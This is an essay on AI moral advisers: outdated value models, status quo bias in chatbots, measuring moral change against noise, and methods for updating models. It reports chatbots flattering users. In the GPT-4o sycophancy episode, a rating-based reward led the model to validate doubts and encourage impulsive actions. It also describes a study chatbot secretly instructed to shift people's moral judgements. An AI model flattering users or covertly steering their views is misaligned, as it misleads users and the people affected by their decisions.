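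Telling a model the date doesn't reliably improve its predictions. Naming a year improved 20% to 44% of them but worsened a similar share, and it helped least with recent years. A company therefore can't rely on adding today's date to the chatbot's instructions to correct an outdated picture of society's values. It would have to supply recent survey results or train the model on them.

An earlier experiment showed that the date of a system's training texts affects its moral associations. *The Moral Choice Machine* (2020), by Patrick Schramowski, Cigdem Turan and colleagues, used a program that represents sentences as points in space, with related sentences close together. In Fitzgeorge-Balfour's *The moral machine*, Turan compares this to a map on which "kill" and "murder" are neighbouring cities and "love" is far away. To score an action, the researchers measured whether a question such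 as "Should I kill?" was closer to "Yes, you should" or to "No, you shouldn't".

The researchers retrained the program on news from 1987, 1996–97 and 2008–09 and on books from 1510 to 1899. "Become a good parent" ranked third among the actions in the 1987 news, first in 1996–97 and ninth in 2008–09. By 2008–09, "go to work" and "go to school" had risen to second and third. "Divorce my wife" ranked 28th in eighteenth-century books and 123rd in nineteenth-century ones.

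These rankings show that old texts can change a system's judgements, but the changes may reflect what people wrote about more than what they valued. It would therefore be a mistake to read the rankings as a history of morals. "Torture my friend" came third in the books from 1510 to 1699, and "smile to a murderer" came fifth in those from the nineteenth century. The 1987 news contained only about 107,000 sentences, and some highly ranked actions, such as loving one's colleagues, never appeared in it.

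### A preference for existing arrangements

An adviser can also resist change because it favours what is already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), they wrote 24 policy dilemmas and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each version to six chatbots, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, and collected 28,800 answers.

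In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but advised keeping it when it was already policy. Overall, the chatbots supported about 70% of existing plans and 34% of new ones. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, so users couldn't avoid this bias toward existing plans by switching to another company's chatbot.

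People have the same tendency. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a nationally representative sample gave lower ratings to a town layout that favoured cycling and walking when they read that it was planned than when they read that it already existed. The chatbots may therefore have learned the bias from human writing, and a value model that matched people perfectly would have it too. Some caution about new policies is also reasonable, because change has costs and an existing policy has at least been tried.

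The policy test doesn't show that chatbots hold outdated values, because the researchers stated the current policy in each prompt. Their results on cars come closer to showing this. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them. Old training data could explain that gap, but so could caution about an expensive purchase. The researchers found no clear bias in advice about recipes or home heating.

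Status quo bias could compound the effect of an outdated value model on advice. If the manager's company already records meetings silently, her question is whether to change an existing practice. An adviser might then advise against the change both because it relies on an old estimate of how many people object and because it is biased toward leaving things as they are.

### Whether people follow poor advice

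A faulty value model does less harm if people ignore the advice it produces. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested whether they do. In December 2022 they repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each participant one of these answers and asked them to judge a trolley problem. In one version, a bystander can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

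The advice changed people's judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Yet 80% of participants said they would have reached the same judgement without the advice. The analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, so it may overstate the effect on people who read carelessly. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports a study of 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. Some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, were resistant to the advice.

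Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether the influence lasts. Their 53 participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then followed secret instructions to argue for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. On average, the high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes were still present two weeks later.

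Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, which could produce the same pattern without any persuasion. The comparison scenarios are a weak check on this because their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but their sample was a small group of young adults recruited through one university. The chatbot was also trying to change people's minds, which an adviser with an outdated value model would not be doing.

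An experiment with an ordinary chatbot and real money gave a different result. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT and some with another person, while others got no advice. Participants found ChatGPT much more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but average donations were £25.80 with ChatGPT, £28.30 with a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, although the experiment couldn't rule out an effect of a few pounds.

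The chatbot's recommendations help explain why. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested a sum in conversation with users, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had adapted to its users. If a user makes her own view clear, an error in the value model may therefore not affect the advice she gets, but she may also lose any benefit from an accurate model.

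Chatbots don't always adapt so readily. On 50 questions of public policy, *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that models could set their opinions aside when a user asked them to argue for a side, but not when she asked a hypothetical question or wanted advice on a real decision. Their opinions influenced the advice about as much as the hypothetical answers, and her stated preference had less influence. The difference may arise because people regard a lottery prize as the winner's own business, whereas a policy affects everyone. If so, a faulty value model would most influence advice on questions that concern other people, including whether to record them.

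None of these experiments tested what happens when an AI adviser tells users that most people accept something to which most people now object. Users might find that mistake harder to resist than a bad argument, because they can't check it by reasoning.

### The objection that advisers assume fixed values

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that outdated data is only part of the problem. They object that Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal assumes each user has a stable set of moral values that software can store and apply. A user could update her entries when her values change, but she may not notice the change until she has acted on outdated advice. Values can also shift suddenly, as they did for many people who watched the video of George Floyd's murder. And because values are connected, it is unclear how the software should adjust the others when a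 user changes one.

Liu, Moore and colleagues also argue that there is no fixed set of values to store. Psychologists distinguish a mental system that attaches learned values directly to actions from one that works out an action's likely consequences. The balance between them varies with time, experience and the complexity of the task, so the same person may judge similar cases differently. On this view, people construct their values as they need them, so there is no moment when a user could enter her "true" ones. They regard this flexibility as a useful response to new situations rather than a defect for software to correct.

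People may want an adviser precisely because they are inconsistent, and an adviser can help with that. If the manager objects to secret recording when her own boss does it but not when she does it herself, an adviser can point this out and let her decide whether the difference matters. Liu and his co-authors object that any mental picture of an event leaves something out, that no objective standard shows which picture is best, and that an external device can't change how the brain forms these pictures. This goes too far, because an external aid can help without changing how the brain works, as a shopping list helps people remember what to buy.

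The objection is also weaker against a model of a whole society. Suppose 40% of people object to silent recording, and each month one person in ten changes her mind, with equal numbers moving in each direction. The total stays at 40%, so a survey could give a reliable figure for the public even when no stored profile would be reliable for a particular person. A society's value model goes out of date when an event moves many people the same way, because their changes no longer cancel out.

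Another option is for advisers to stop giving verdicts. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) reports that some scholars think advisers should encourage reflection and leave the judgement to the user. This reduces the harm from an outdated stored value, because the user can reject it during the conversation. But the adviser still has to choose which questions to raise. If its stored values came from a time when few people minded recording, it might never ask the manager how her staff would feel about being recorded.

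Liu and his co-authors suggest a narrower adviser for doctors. Medicine has plentiful records, trained ethicists and four widely taught principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Even so, they warn that an adviser trained on past decisions can only be as good as those decisions. They doubt that past policing could teach an adviser how officers should treat Black citizens. A more accurate record of what officers did would make the advice on that question worse.

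## Telling moral change from noise

Suppose an employee says in May that silent recording is harmless and in June that it is wrong. She may have found out that her employer uses the summaries in performance reviews, and changed her moral view. She may never have thought about the subject before May and still be making up her mind. Or she may have been tired in June, or so nearly indifferent that she answered at random. A company that ignores her new answer will miss a real change in the first case, but one that updates its value model will mistake noise for a moral change in the last.

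### Answers with no settled opinion behind them

People who grade chatbot answers sometimes contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange with a chatbot at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted the cases by likely cause:

| Cause | What happens | Share |
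|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but answers because the task requires it | 57% |
| Constructed preference | The person forms an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind | 32% |
| Measurement artefact | The person misreads or misunderstands the task | 9% |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view that hasn't settled yet | 2% |

One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Such a reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. The share attributed to each cause is a rough estimate, because Ghafouri and colleagues inferred the causes largely from the content of each exchange.

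Weak preferences are especially unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons after three days. They were so inconsistent when they had rated one answer only slightly better than another that the researchers tested their models only on strong preferences. A company that did the same with moral questions would remove some noise, but it would also discard the answers of people who were partway through changing their minds.

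### The kidney experiment

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) measured how much people's moral choices vary over several days. Participants chose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. They saw eight features of each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. The task resembles the one that Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the researchers, had proposed with Skorburg.

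People completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, with no more than three days between sessions. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and features so that people wouldn't recognise them. Two of the six were lopsided. In one, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second only 10, but the second did better on the other seven features. In the two hardest comparisons, each patient did better on four of the eight features.

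Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five.

On average, participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and were most consistent on the lopsided ones. Someone who flipped a coin every time would depart from her most common answer about 34% of the time over three sessions and 38% over five. On the least stable comparison, participants therefore departed from their most common answer more than half as often as they would have by answering at random.

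People were less consistent when they found a comparison hard, considered more features or took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise. But random noise would also make people less consistent on hard comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose scores for two patients differ by 2 points picks the lower-scoring patient 12% of the time. If the scores differ by half a point, she picks the lower-scoring patient 38% of the time, even though her values haven't changed.

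The researchers also tested whether participants' way of deciding had changed. For each person, they fitted a separate statistical model to the choices from each session. They then had two sessions' models predict the same 10,000 random comparisons and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, the stability is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A value of 1 means they always agree.

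Stability was lower between sessions that were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12. Two models of a perfectly consistent person could still differ on some comparisons, because 60 choices aren't enough to estimate the weights of eight features exactly. But this error shouldn't grow with the number of days between sessions, so the decline is some evidence that people's way of deciding had changed.

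Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on both measures:

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Model of the person's choices | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the feature they considered most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but used more features to begin with |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
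| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and changed how much each one counted |

"Unstable" here means less stable than the typical participant. A split at the median would class half the participants as unstable even if everyone were very consistent.

### Prediction errors and time

People with unstable answers and unstable models were harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were stable on both measures. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that they fine-tuned on everyone's choices together, though GPT-2 made more errors in every group. No program could have avoided all of these errors. If someone departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, a program that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20% of the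 time.

A rise in errors over time is better evidence of real change. If a person's values stay the same and her answers vary randomly, a program trained on Monday's choices should make as many errors on Wednesday's choices as on the following week's. Keswani and colleagues trained a network on each session and tested it on the later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, networks trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors as the number of comparisons since training increased. For networks trained on the second session, the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The trends for other participants were smaller.

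How these people made their choices had therefore probably changed, but not necessarily because their moral views had. They might have grown bored after hundreds of similar comparisons. They answered faster than the people with unstable answers but stable models, which suggests they deliberated less.

The experiment can't show how often people change their moral views over the years that a value model may be in use, because participants who completed all five sessions took only a little over eight days on average. Also, the patients were hypothetical, and the participants were members of the public, whose choices may differ from those of transplant doctors.

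### Why people change their answers

Many participants ended up basing their choices on fewer features. Their earlier choices are a better guide to their values if they were tired and looking for a shortcut, but the later ones are better if practice helped them work out what mattered to them. Both explanations fit the same choices, so collecting more choices wouldn't settle which sessions a kidney-allocation system should learn from.

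Asking again can help to rule out chance. Suppose that 5% of the employees who accept silent recording change their view in a given month, and that 10% of all answers are slips that don't reflect the person's view. If one of these employees now says that recording is wrong, there is a 32% chance that she has changed her mind. If she says so again a month later, the chance rises to 81%, provided that her slips are independent and her view hasn't changed again in the meantime. Repetition wouldn't help if she misunderstood the question in the same way each time.

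Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested whether changes in people's moral judgments last. They asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save others, and repeated the questions about a week later. On average, 14% of people moved from one side of the seven-point scale to the other. If new reasons had changed their minds, most should have kept their new view. But when 241 of the 288 participants answered a third time, people who had changed an answer before were more likely to change it again.

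Participants' own accounts also suggest that most of the changes did not come from reflection. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it outside the study, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people often misjudge their own reasons, so some of the other changes may have come from reflection that participants didn't remember.

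People's stated reasons could still reveal differences that their choices don't show. One employee might turn against recording because of the performance reviews, and another because she had an argument with her manager that morning. They would give the same survey answers but explain them differently. An interviewer could also test an explanation by asking the first employee whether she would accept recording if the company promised never to use it in reviews. If she still objected, the reviews couldn't be her whole reason.

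People's explanations don't always match their choices. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers based their choices on few features but said that more had mattered. They may have described what they thought should count, or the statistical models may have missed considerations that seldom changed their choices.

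### Legitimate and arbitrary change

Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow "legitimate" changes, such as those from reflection or experience, and ignore arbitrary ones caused by fatigue or inattention. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain why many changes fit neither description. When someone learns a relevant fact, a system can aim at what she would want if she were well informed. But her values can also drift, or she can decide to care about something new, and then her later values are no better informed than her earlier ones.

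The reason people's values changed matters a great deal if the adviser treats those values as evidence about what is right. But to forecast how the staff will react to next week's recording, it only needs to know whether the change will last until then.

A company that defers to the public is in a more awkward position, because if it accepted only the changes it considered well reasoned, it would be imposing its own moral opinions. It could reasonably wait until a change had lasted several months before acting on it. It would also have to check whether its own chatbot had caused the change.

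The right technical remedy depends on why people's answers change. Giving recent answers more weight suits real changes in values, while methods that tolerate random errors suit noise. According to Keswani and colleagues, existing methods don't distinguish real changes from noise.

### Which self to follow

Even when a change in values is lasting and sincere, it may be unclear whose values should guide a decision. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a single measurement can misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. Several measurements, however, may conflict with one another. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined eight intuitive ways for an AI system to handle changing preferences and concluded that there may be no definitive account of which is best.

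The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group on whose behalf the present self decides. The present self should score each possible outcome by a weighted average of how much all these selves value it, then choose the option with the best expected score. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short statement of the idea, he suggests that the present self may count for somewhat more than the others. Past selves may also deserve some weight if they made sacrifices that put the person where she is now.

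Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child. She now values a childless life at 6 and parenthood at 4, but if she becomes a parent, she will come to value parenthood at 9. If she stays childless, her values won't change. Leaving her past selves aside and giving her future self a weight of *w*, parenthood scores

4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w

This exceeds 6 when *w* is greater than 0.4. If there is only an 80% chance that parenthood will change her values, the expected score is 4 + 4*w*, which exceeds 6 only when her future self gets more than half the weight.

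The calculation assumes that a 9 for her future self means the same as a 9 for her present self, which is hard to establish. It also gives weight to values simply because she will hold them. Suppose a manager is considering a job that would gradually make her enjoy spying on her staff. Her future self would be very satisfied, but that seems a poor reason to take the job. Pettigrew's approach lets her give that self little weight, but she needs a moral reason to do so, and averaging doesn't provide one. An adviser that used his method would still have to decide which changes in values deserve respect.

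L. A. Paul raises an earlier difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014), to which Pettigrew's book responds. Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about most. Paul argues that becoming a parent can do both. The woman in the example can't know what being a parent will be like for her, so she can't arrive at the 9 by imagining it. Paul suggests she could instead choose based on whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

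One objection is that people often make rational decisions under uncertainty. If 70% of parents like her value their new lives at 9 and the other 30% value theirs at 2, she can use the expected value of 6.9 without knowing what parenthood feels like. Paul replies that a person who makes such a personal decision from statistics about others gives up her own perspective, so the choice isn't authentically hers. That seems too strict if she treats the statistics as one consideration among several. An AI adviser could tell her how other people's values changed after they had children and how uncertain that evidence is, then leave her to decide how much her future self should count.

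Paul's problem is less serious for the question about recording. The manager can see that her staff may resent a secret recording without knowing what it would be like to become a different person.

### From individuals to a population

Random changes by individuals mostly cancel out in a survey. With 1,000 respondents in each of two surveys, chance alone seldom produces a difference of more than about four percentage points. The 15-point rise over two years in the recording example would therefore be clear evidence of a change in the population, even if nobody could say which respondents had really changed their minds.

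But random errors cancel out completely only when opinion is evenly divided. Suppose that 10% of people on each side give the opposite answer by mistake. When 40% really object to recording, the survey will show 42%, because 6% of all respondents wrongly say they object and only 4% wrongly say they don't. When 70% object, it will show 66%. A real increase of 30 points will look like one of 24, so random errors can make a value model underestimate moral change.

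Inconsistent people's ratings may also be skewed in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, and found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Random answering could explain some of this skew, since random ratings average about 50 and would pull down the score of any request that most people consider very harmful. Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't remove the skew, whatever its cause.

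A population's attitudes can also change when few of its members change theirs, because young people replace older ones. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 attitudes and behaviours in American surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed, but somewhat favoured the idea that people keep the outlook they formed early in life over the idea that they keep updating it. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, notes that studies of this kind cover short periods, and that longer-running ones increasingly find changes after major life events.

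Generational replacement is too slow to explain the 30-point rise in the recording example. If 2% of adults die each year and the same number of young people take their place, the share who object to recording can rise by at most two points a year, even if every newcomer objects and nobody who died did. Over four years, that accounts for at most eight of the 30 points. The rest would have to come from people who changed their minds, and a company would need to ask some of them why before treating their new view as evidence that silent recording is wrong.

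## Updating the value model in small steps

Once a company is confident that opinion about silent recording has changed, it has to update its chatbot. The most thorough way is to repeat the whole training process with newer text and new preference comparisons, but companies more often repeat only the later stages. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in about a year, each involving new fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

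Freedman (2026) argues in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that developers will postpone updates if they cost too much. She imagines that the researchers who founded the field of AI at Dartmouth College in 1956 had succeeded at once and given their system the values of their time. If people had used it as widely as they use chatbots now, it would have kept promoting 1950s values to later generations. This could cause value lock-in, in which values change much more slowly or stop changing because AI systems keep reinforcing earlier ones.

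Cheaper updates change less of the system, and each has its own weakness:

| Update | What it changes | Cost and speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Everything the model has learned | Slowest and most expensive | Unintended changes to other values |
| Fine-tuning that favours recent comparisons | The model's general leanings | One round of fine-tuning | Mistaking noise for change |
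| Looking up current norms | What the model reads before it answers | Editing an entry takes minutes | Finding the wrong norm |
| Correction by users | One user's advice, or everyone's if it feeds into training | Immediate for one user | Rewarding agreement |
| Adding simulated jurors | Which of several answers the user gets | A few comparisons from each new person | Missing new moral concerns |

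### Giving recent answers more weight

Ordinary training counts a four-year-old comparison as much as one from last week. If people have changed their minds in between, the old and new comparisons contradict each other, and the training method treats the conflict as random error. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted the training method DPO to give each comparison a weight:

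weight = γᵃ

Here *a* is the comparison's age in periods, counted back from the newest data, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. If γ is 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 periods.

Suppose that 100 new people a month give their view of silent recording, as objections rise from 40% to 70% over the four years of the recording example. At the end, the model's estimate depends on γ:

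| Monthly γ | Estimated share who object | Margin of error from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all comparisons count equally) | 55% | 1.4 points |
| 0.95 | 61% | 1.7 points |
| 0.8 | 68% | 3.3 points |

A lower γ brings the estimate closer to the true 70% but makes it less precise, because fewer people's answers count for much. Son and colleagues separate the same two errors in their mathematical analysis, calling the error from limited data a learning error and the error from old data a tracking error.

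One experiment took survey questions on global issues and gradually changed the answers over 100 periods from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese people or Brazilians. It then tested whether a Llama model could tell which of two answers people in the final period would prefer. The model was right more than 60% of the time when trained on weighted comparisons and about 55% with ordinary training. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped, much as naming a year did little for the models Saha and colleagues tested. In other experiments, preferences changed suddenly near the end, and the gap between the methods grew to as much as 20 points. Weighting did no harm when preferences stayed the same.

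These results depend on simulated changes whose timing the researchers knew. In one set of experiments they calculated γ from the date of the change, which a company wouldn't know. Keswani and colleagues found that people often contradict themselves within days, so a low γ could give an answer someone gave while tired yesterday more influence than a careful one from last year.

Weighting by age also discounts old answers on every subject, even where nobody has changed her mind. An employee who has turned against silent recording probably still thinks it is wrong to lie to a client. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a small program meant to discount only what is out of date. The program chooses which of several language models' answers to show a user, and tracks how much evidence it has about each feature of an answer. When a user's rating differs from the prediction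 by more than the recent average difference for that user, the program reduces its confidence about the features of that answer but not about other features.

They tested selective forgetting on ratings that 1,500 people had given to answers from 21 language models, and simulated a moderate change in preferences. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount or discard all old data alike. It also runs on an ordinary processor, because the language models stay unchanged. However, it can react to a single surprising rating. That is useful if someone's taste in answers has changed, but risky for moral judgements, where a surprising rating is often a mistake. The ratings covered general qualities such as helpfulness and fluency, so the experiment doesn't show how well selective forgetting works for moral views.

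### Looking up current norms

A company can also keep the model unchanged and give it up-to-date norms to read. *Align on the Fly* (2023), an early attempt, collected 957,778 rules, nearly all of them Chinese laws and regulations, plus about 4,000 moral rules from school textbooks, professional codes and a database of social norms. When a user asks a question, a program finds the rules closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt. Changing a rule only requires editing the collection.

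The rules improved accuracy much more on legal questions than on moral ones. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84% to 95% on questions generated from particular laws, but only from 56.1% to 56.6% on questions about social norms. Some models did slightly worse on moral questions with the rules than without them.

One difficulty is finding the right rule. A question about a statute usually shares words with it, but a user with a moral problem tells a story that may share no words with the relevant rule. Han, Yeom and Kim (2026), in *IREA*, give the example of someone who stops contacting a friend after repeated disrespect. The relevant rule might be that people may distance themselves from friends who treat them badly. The paper's method has a language model rewrite both the story and every rule as a situation and a behaviour, then compares the rewritten versions.

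On a set of everyday dilemmas, the new method put the right rule first 35% of the time, up from 21% with a plain search. The rules also helped Qwen, a small open model, which judged 58% of the dilemmas correctly without a rule, 68% with the new method's top rule and 79% with the right one. But when GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, received the top rule from a plain search, its accuracy fell from 71% to 69%. A rule that doesn't fit can make a model that already has reasonable moral judgement less accurate. Even with the right rule, Qwen would probably score below 79% in real use, because another AI model had written a rule for each dilemma, and a real collection wouldn't match users' problems so closely.

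In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw a much larger drop. They asked a small Qwen model for advice about situations in different cultures and counted how many replies reflected at least one relevant norm. The share was 81% without help and 45% when a keyword search supplied the norms. They replaced the search with a second model, trained to write out the norms that apply to a situation. For example, when a user asks about sunscreen, it can add that she should dress modestly at her destination. The share was then 82%, and on another test it rose from 52% to 77%. The norm-writing model improved all fourteen chatbots they tried it with. But it stores norms in its own weights, so a company would have to retrain it when norms change. That is cheaper than retraining the chatbot but slower than editing a list.

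Supplying a norm doesn't erase the one the chatbot has already learned. In *The Culture Within* (2026), researchers gave models a norm that contradicted what they had learned about a country, then blocked the supplied norm from influencing the answer. Models that had learned the original norm usually went back to it. An adviser that relies on lookup could therefore give the manager current advice once and outdated advice later, if she rewords her question and the search misses the entry.

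The collection could hold survey results instead of rules. For example, an entry might record that in March, 70% of office workers in the country objected to unannounced recording. The manager could use it to judge how her staff were likely to react, and she could see from its date when it needed replacing. A rule such as "always announce recordings" doesn't show her how many workers did not object, or give her a reason to doubt it later.

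### Correction by users

The user is the quickest source of new information. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a proof of how much the user's corrections can help. If her preferences change and the system never learns from feedback after it acts, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If it corrects itself at the first mistake after each change, it makes about one mistake per change. Someone who changed her preferences three times over 1,000 questions would have to correct it about three times.

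The proof assumes that the manager's feedback reveals the right answer. That is reasonable for questions about her own preferences, but not for questions about what other people value. Suppose an adviser correctly tells her that most of her staff would object to a silent recording. She wanted to hear that nobody would mind, so she gives the answer a thumbs-down. Her staff never see the answer, so they can't rate it. If the company trains on thousands of such ratings, the chatbot learns what managers like to hear about their staff.

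In a related failure, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

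An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An accurate answer scores one point more than a flattering one on the main signal, but the flattering one scores two points more on user ratings. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for 20%, the accurate answer leads by 0.8 to 0.4. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 to 0.6. The model then learns to flatter, even though nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

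OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the problem. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. That reaction couldn't have exposed the fault, because people who like flattery also rate it highly in a trial. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

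The company could at least reverse the change quickly. Late on Sunday 27 April it altered the instructions given to the model before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when user trials looked good. A company that uses ratings to update a value model needs a similar check from outside the conversation, such as a survey of the people the advice affects.

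OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had contributed, including one to how the model remembers users, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings alone mattered. The episode also involved flattery in general, not estimates of public opinion. But the incentive is the same, because users can reward an answer for agreeing with them even if it is inaccurate.

### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

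Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, a method Freedman proposes, collects new judgements from a sample of the public instead of relying on users. It keeps different people's values separate until the system has to choose an answer.

The developers begin with a large set of preference comparisons that record who made each choice. They use it to learn a small number of reward bases, which are scoring functions that everyone shares. One basis might score an answer by how far it protects people from harm, and another by how far it respects authority. Each person has a weight for each basis, which sets how much it counts for her and is negative if she dislikes what it measures. Her score for an answer is the sum of its basis scores, each multiplied by her weight for that basis. The developers use the Bradley–Terry model to fit the bases and weights jointly to people's choices.

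When a user asks a question, a language model writes several different answers. A jury of these personal scoring models ranks the answers, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the user receives the winning answer.

As values change, the developers recruit new people and ask them some of the original comparison questions. They keep the bases fixed, calculate only the new people's weights, and add these people to the pool of possible jurors. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a person's weights. Neither the language model nor the bases need retraining, so each update takes little computation. The system follows changes that have already happened, unlike ProgressGym, which is designed to predict how values will change.

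The jury's vote decides which answer the user gets, so the public's values have authority over the answer. This makes the jury better suited to setting a chatbot's default than to telling a manager how her staff will react. But the system models each juror separately, so developers could also use it to count how many jurors would object to a silent recording.

### Simulated juries from three centuries

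Freedman tested the method with simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, who made all the comparisons. She set their values by hand, without historical data. She also chose the bases instead of learning them, taking six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

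The sixteenth-century population was 75% traditionalist and 25% reformist, the twentieth-century population was half traditionalist and half liberal, and the twenty-first-century population was 70% progressive and 30% conservative. Individuals varied randomly around their group's average.

An AI model wrote the answers to the moral questions, and two other copies of it rated how far each answer upheld or opposed the six concerns, from −2 to 2. One question was whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. The table shows the average weights of two groups and the ratings of two answers:

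| Concern | Weight for 16th-century traditionalists | Weight for 21st-century progressives | Rating of a "no" based on divine order | Rating of an unconditional "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Equality | −1.0 | 1.2 | −2 | 2 |
| Proportionality | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Loyalty | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Authority | 1.2 | −0.4 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Purity | 1.2 | −0.6 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying and adding gives the typical traditionalist a score of 7.2 for the "no" and −4.0 for the "yes". The typical progressive's scores are −3.6 and 5.1.

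To test how well weights can be estimated, Freedman had each simulated person make 20 comparisons on other questions, such as whether blasphemy should be a crime, with random errors. She then estimated the person's weights from those choices and used them to rank the answers to three new questions. The estimated and true weights put a pair of answers in the same order 91% of the time for the sixteenth century, 86% for the twentieth and 90% for the twenty-first. So 20 comparisons can recover a person's ranking fairly well if that person judges only by these six concerns. The ranking would probably be less accurate for real people, who also use other considerations.

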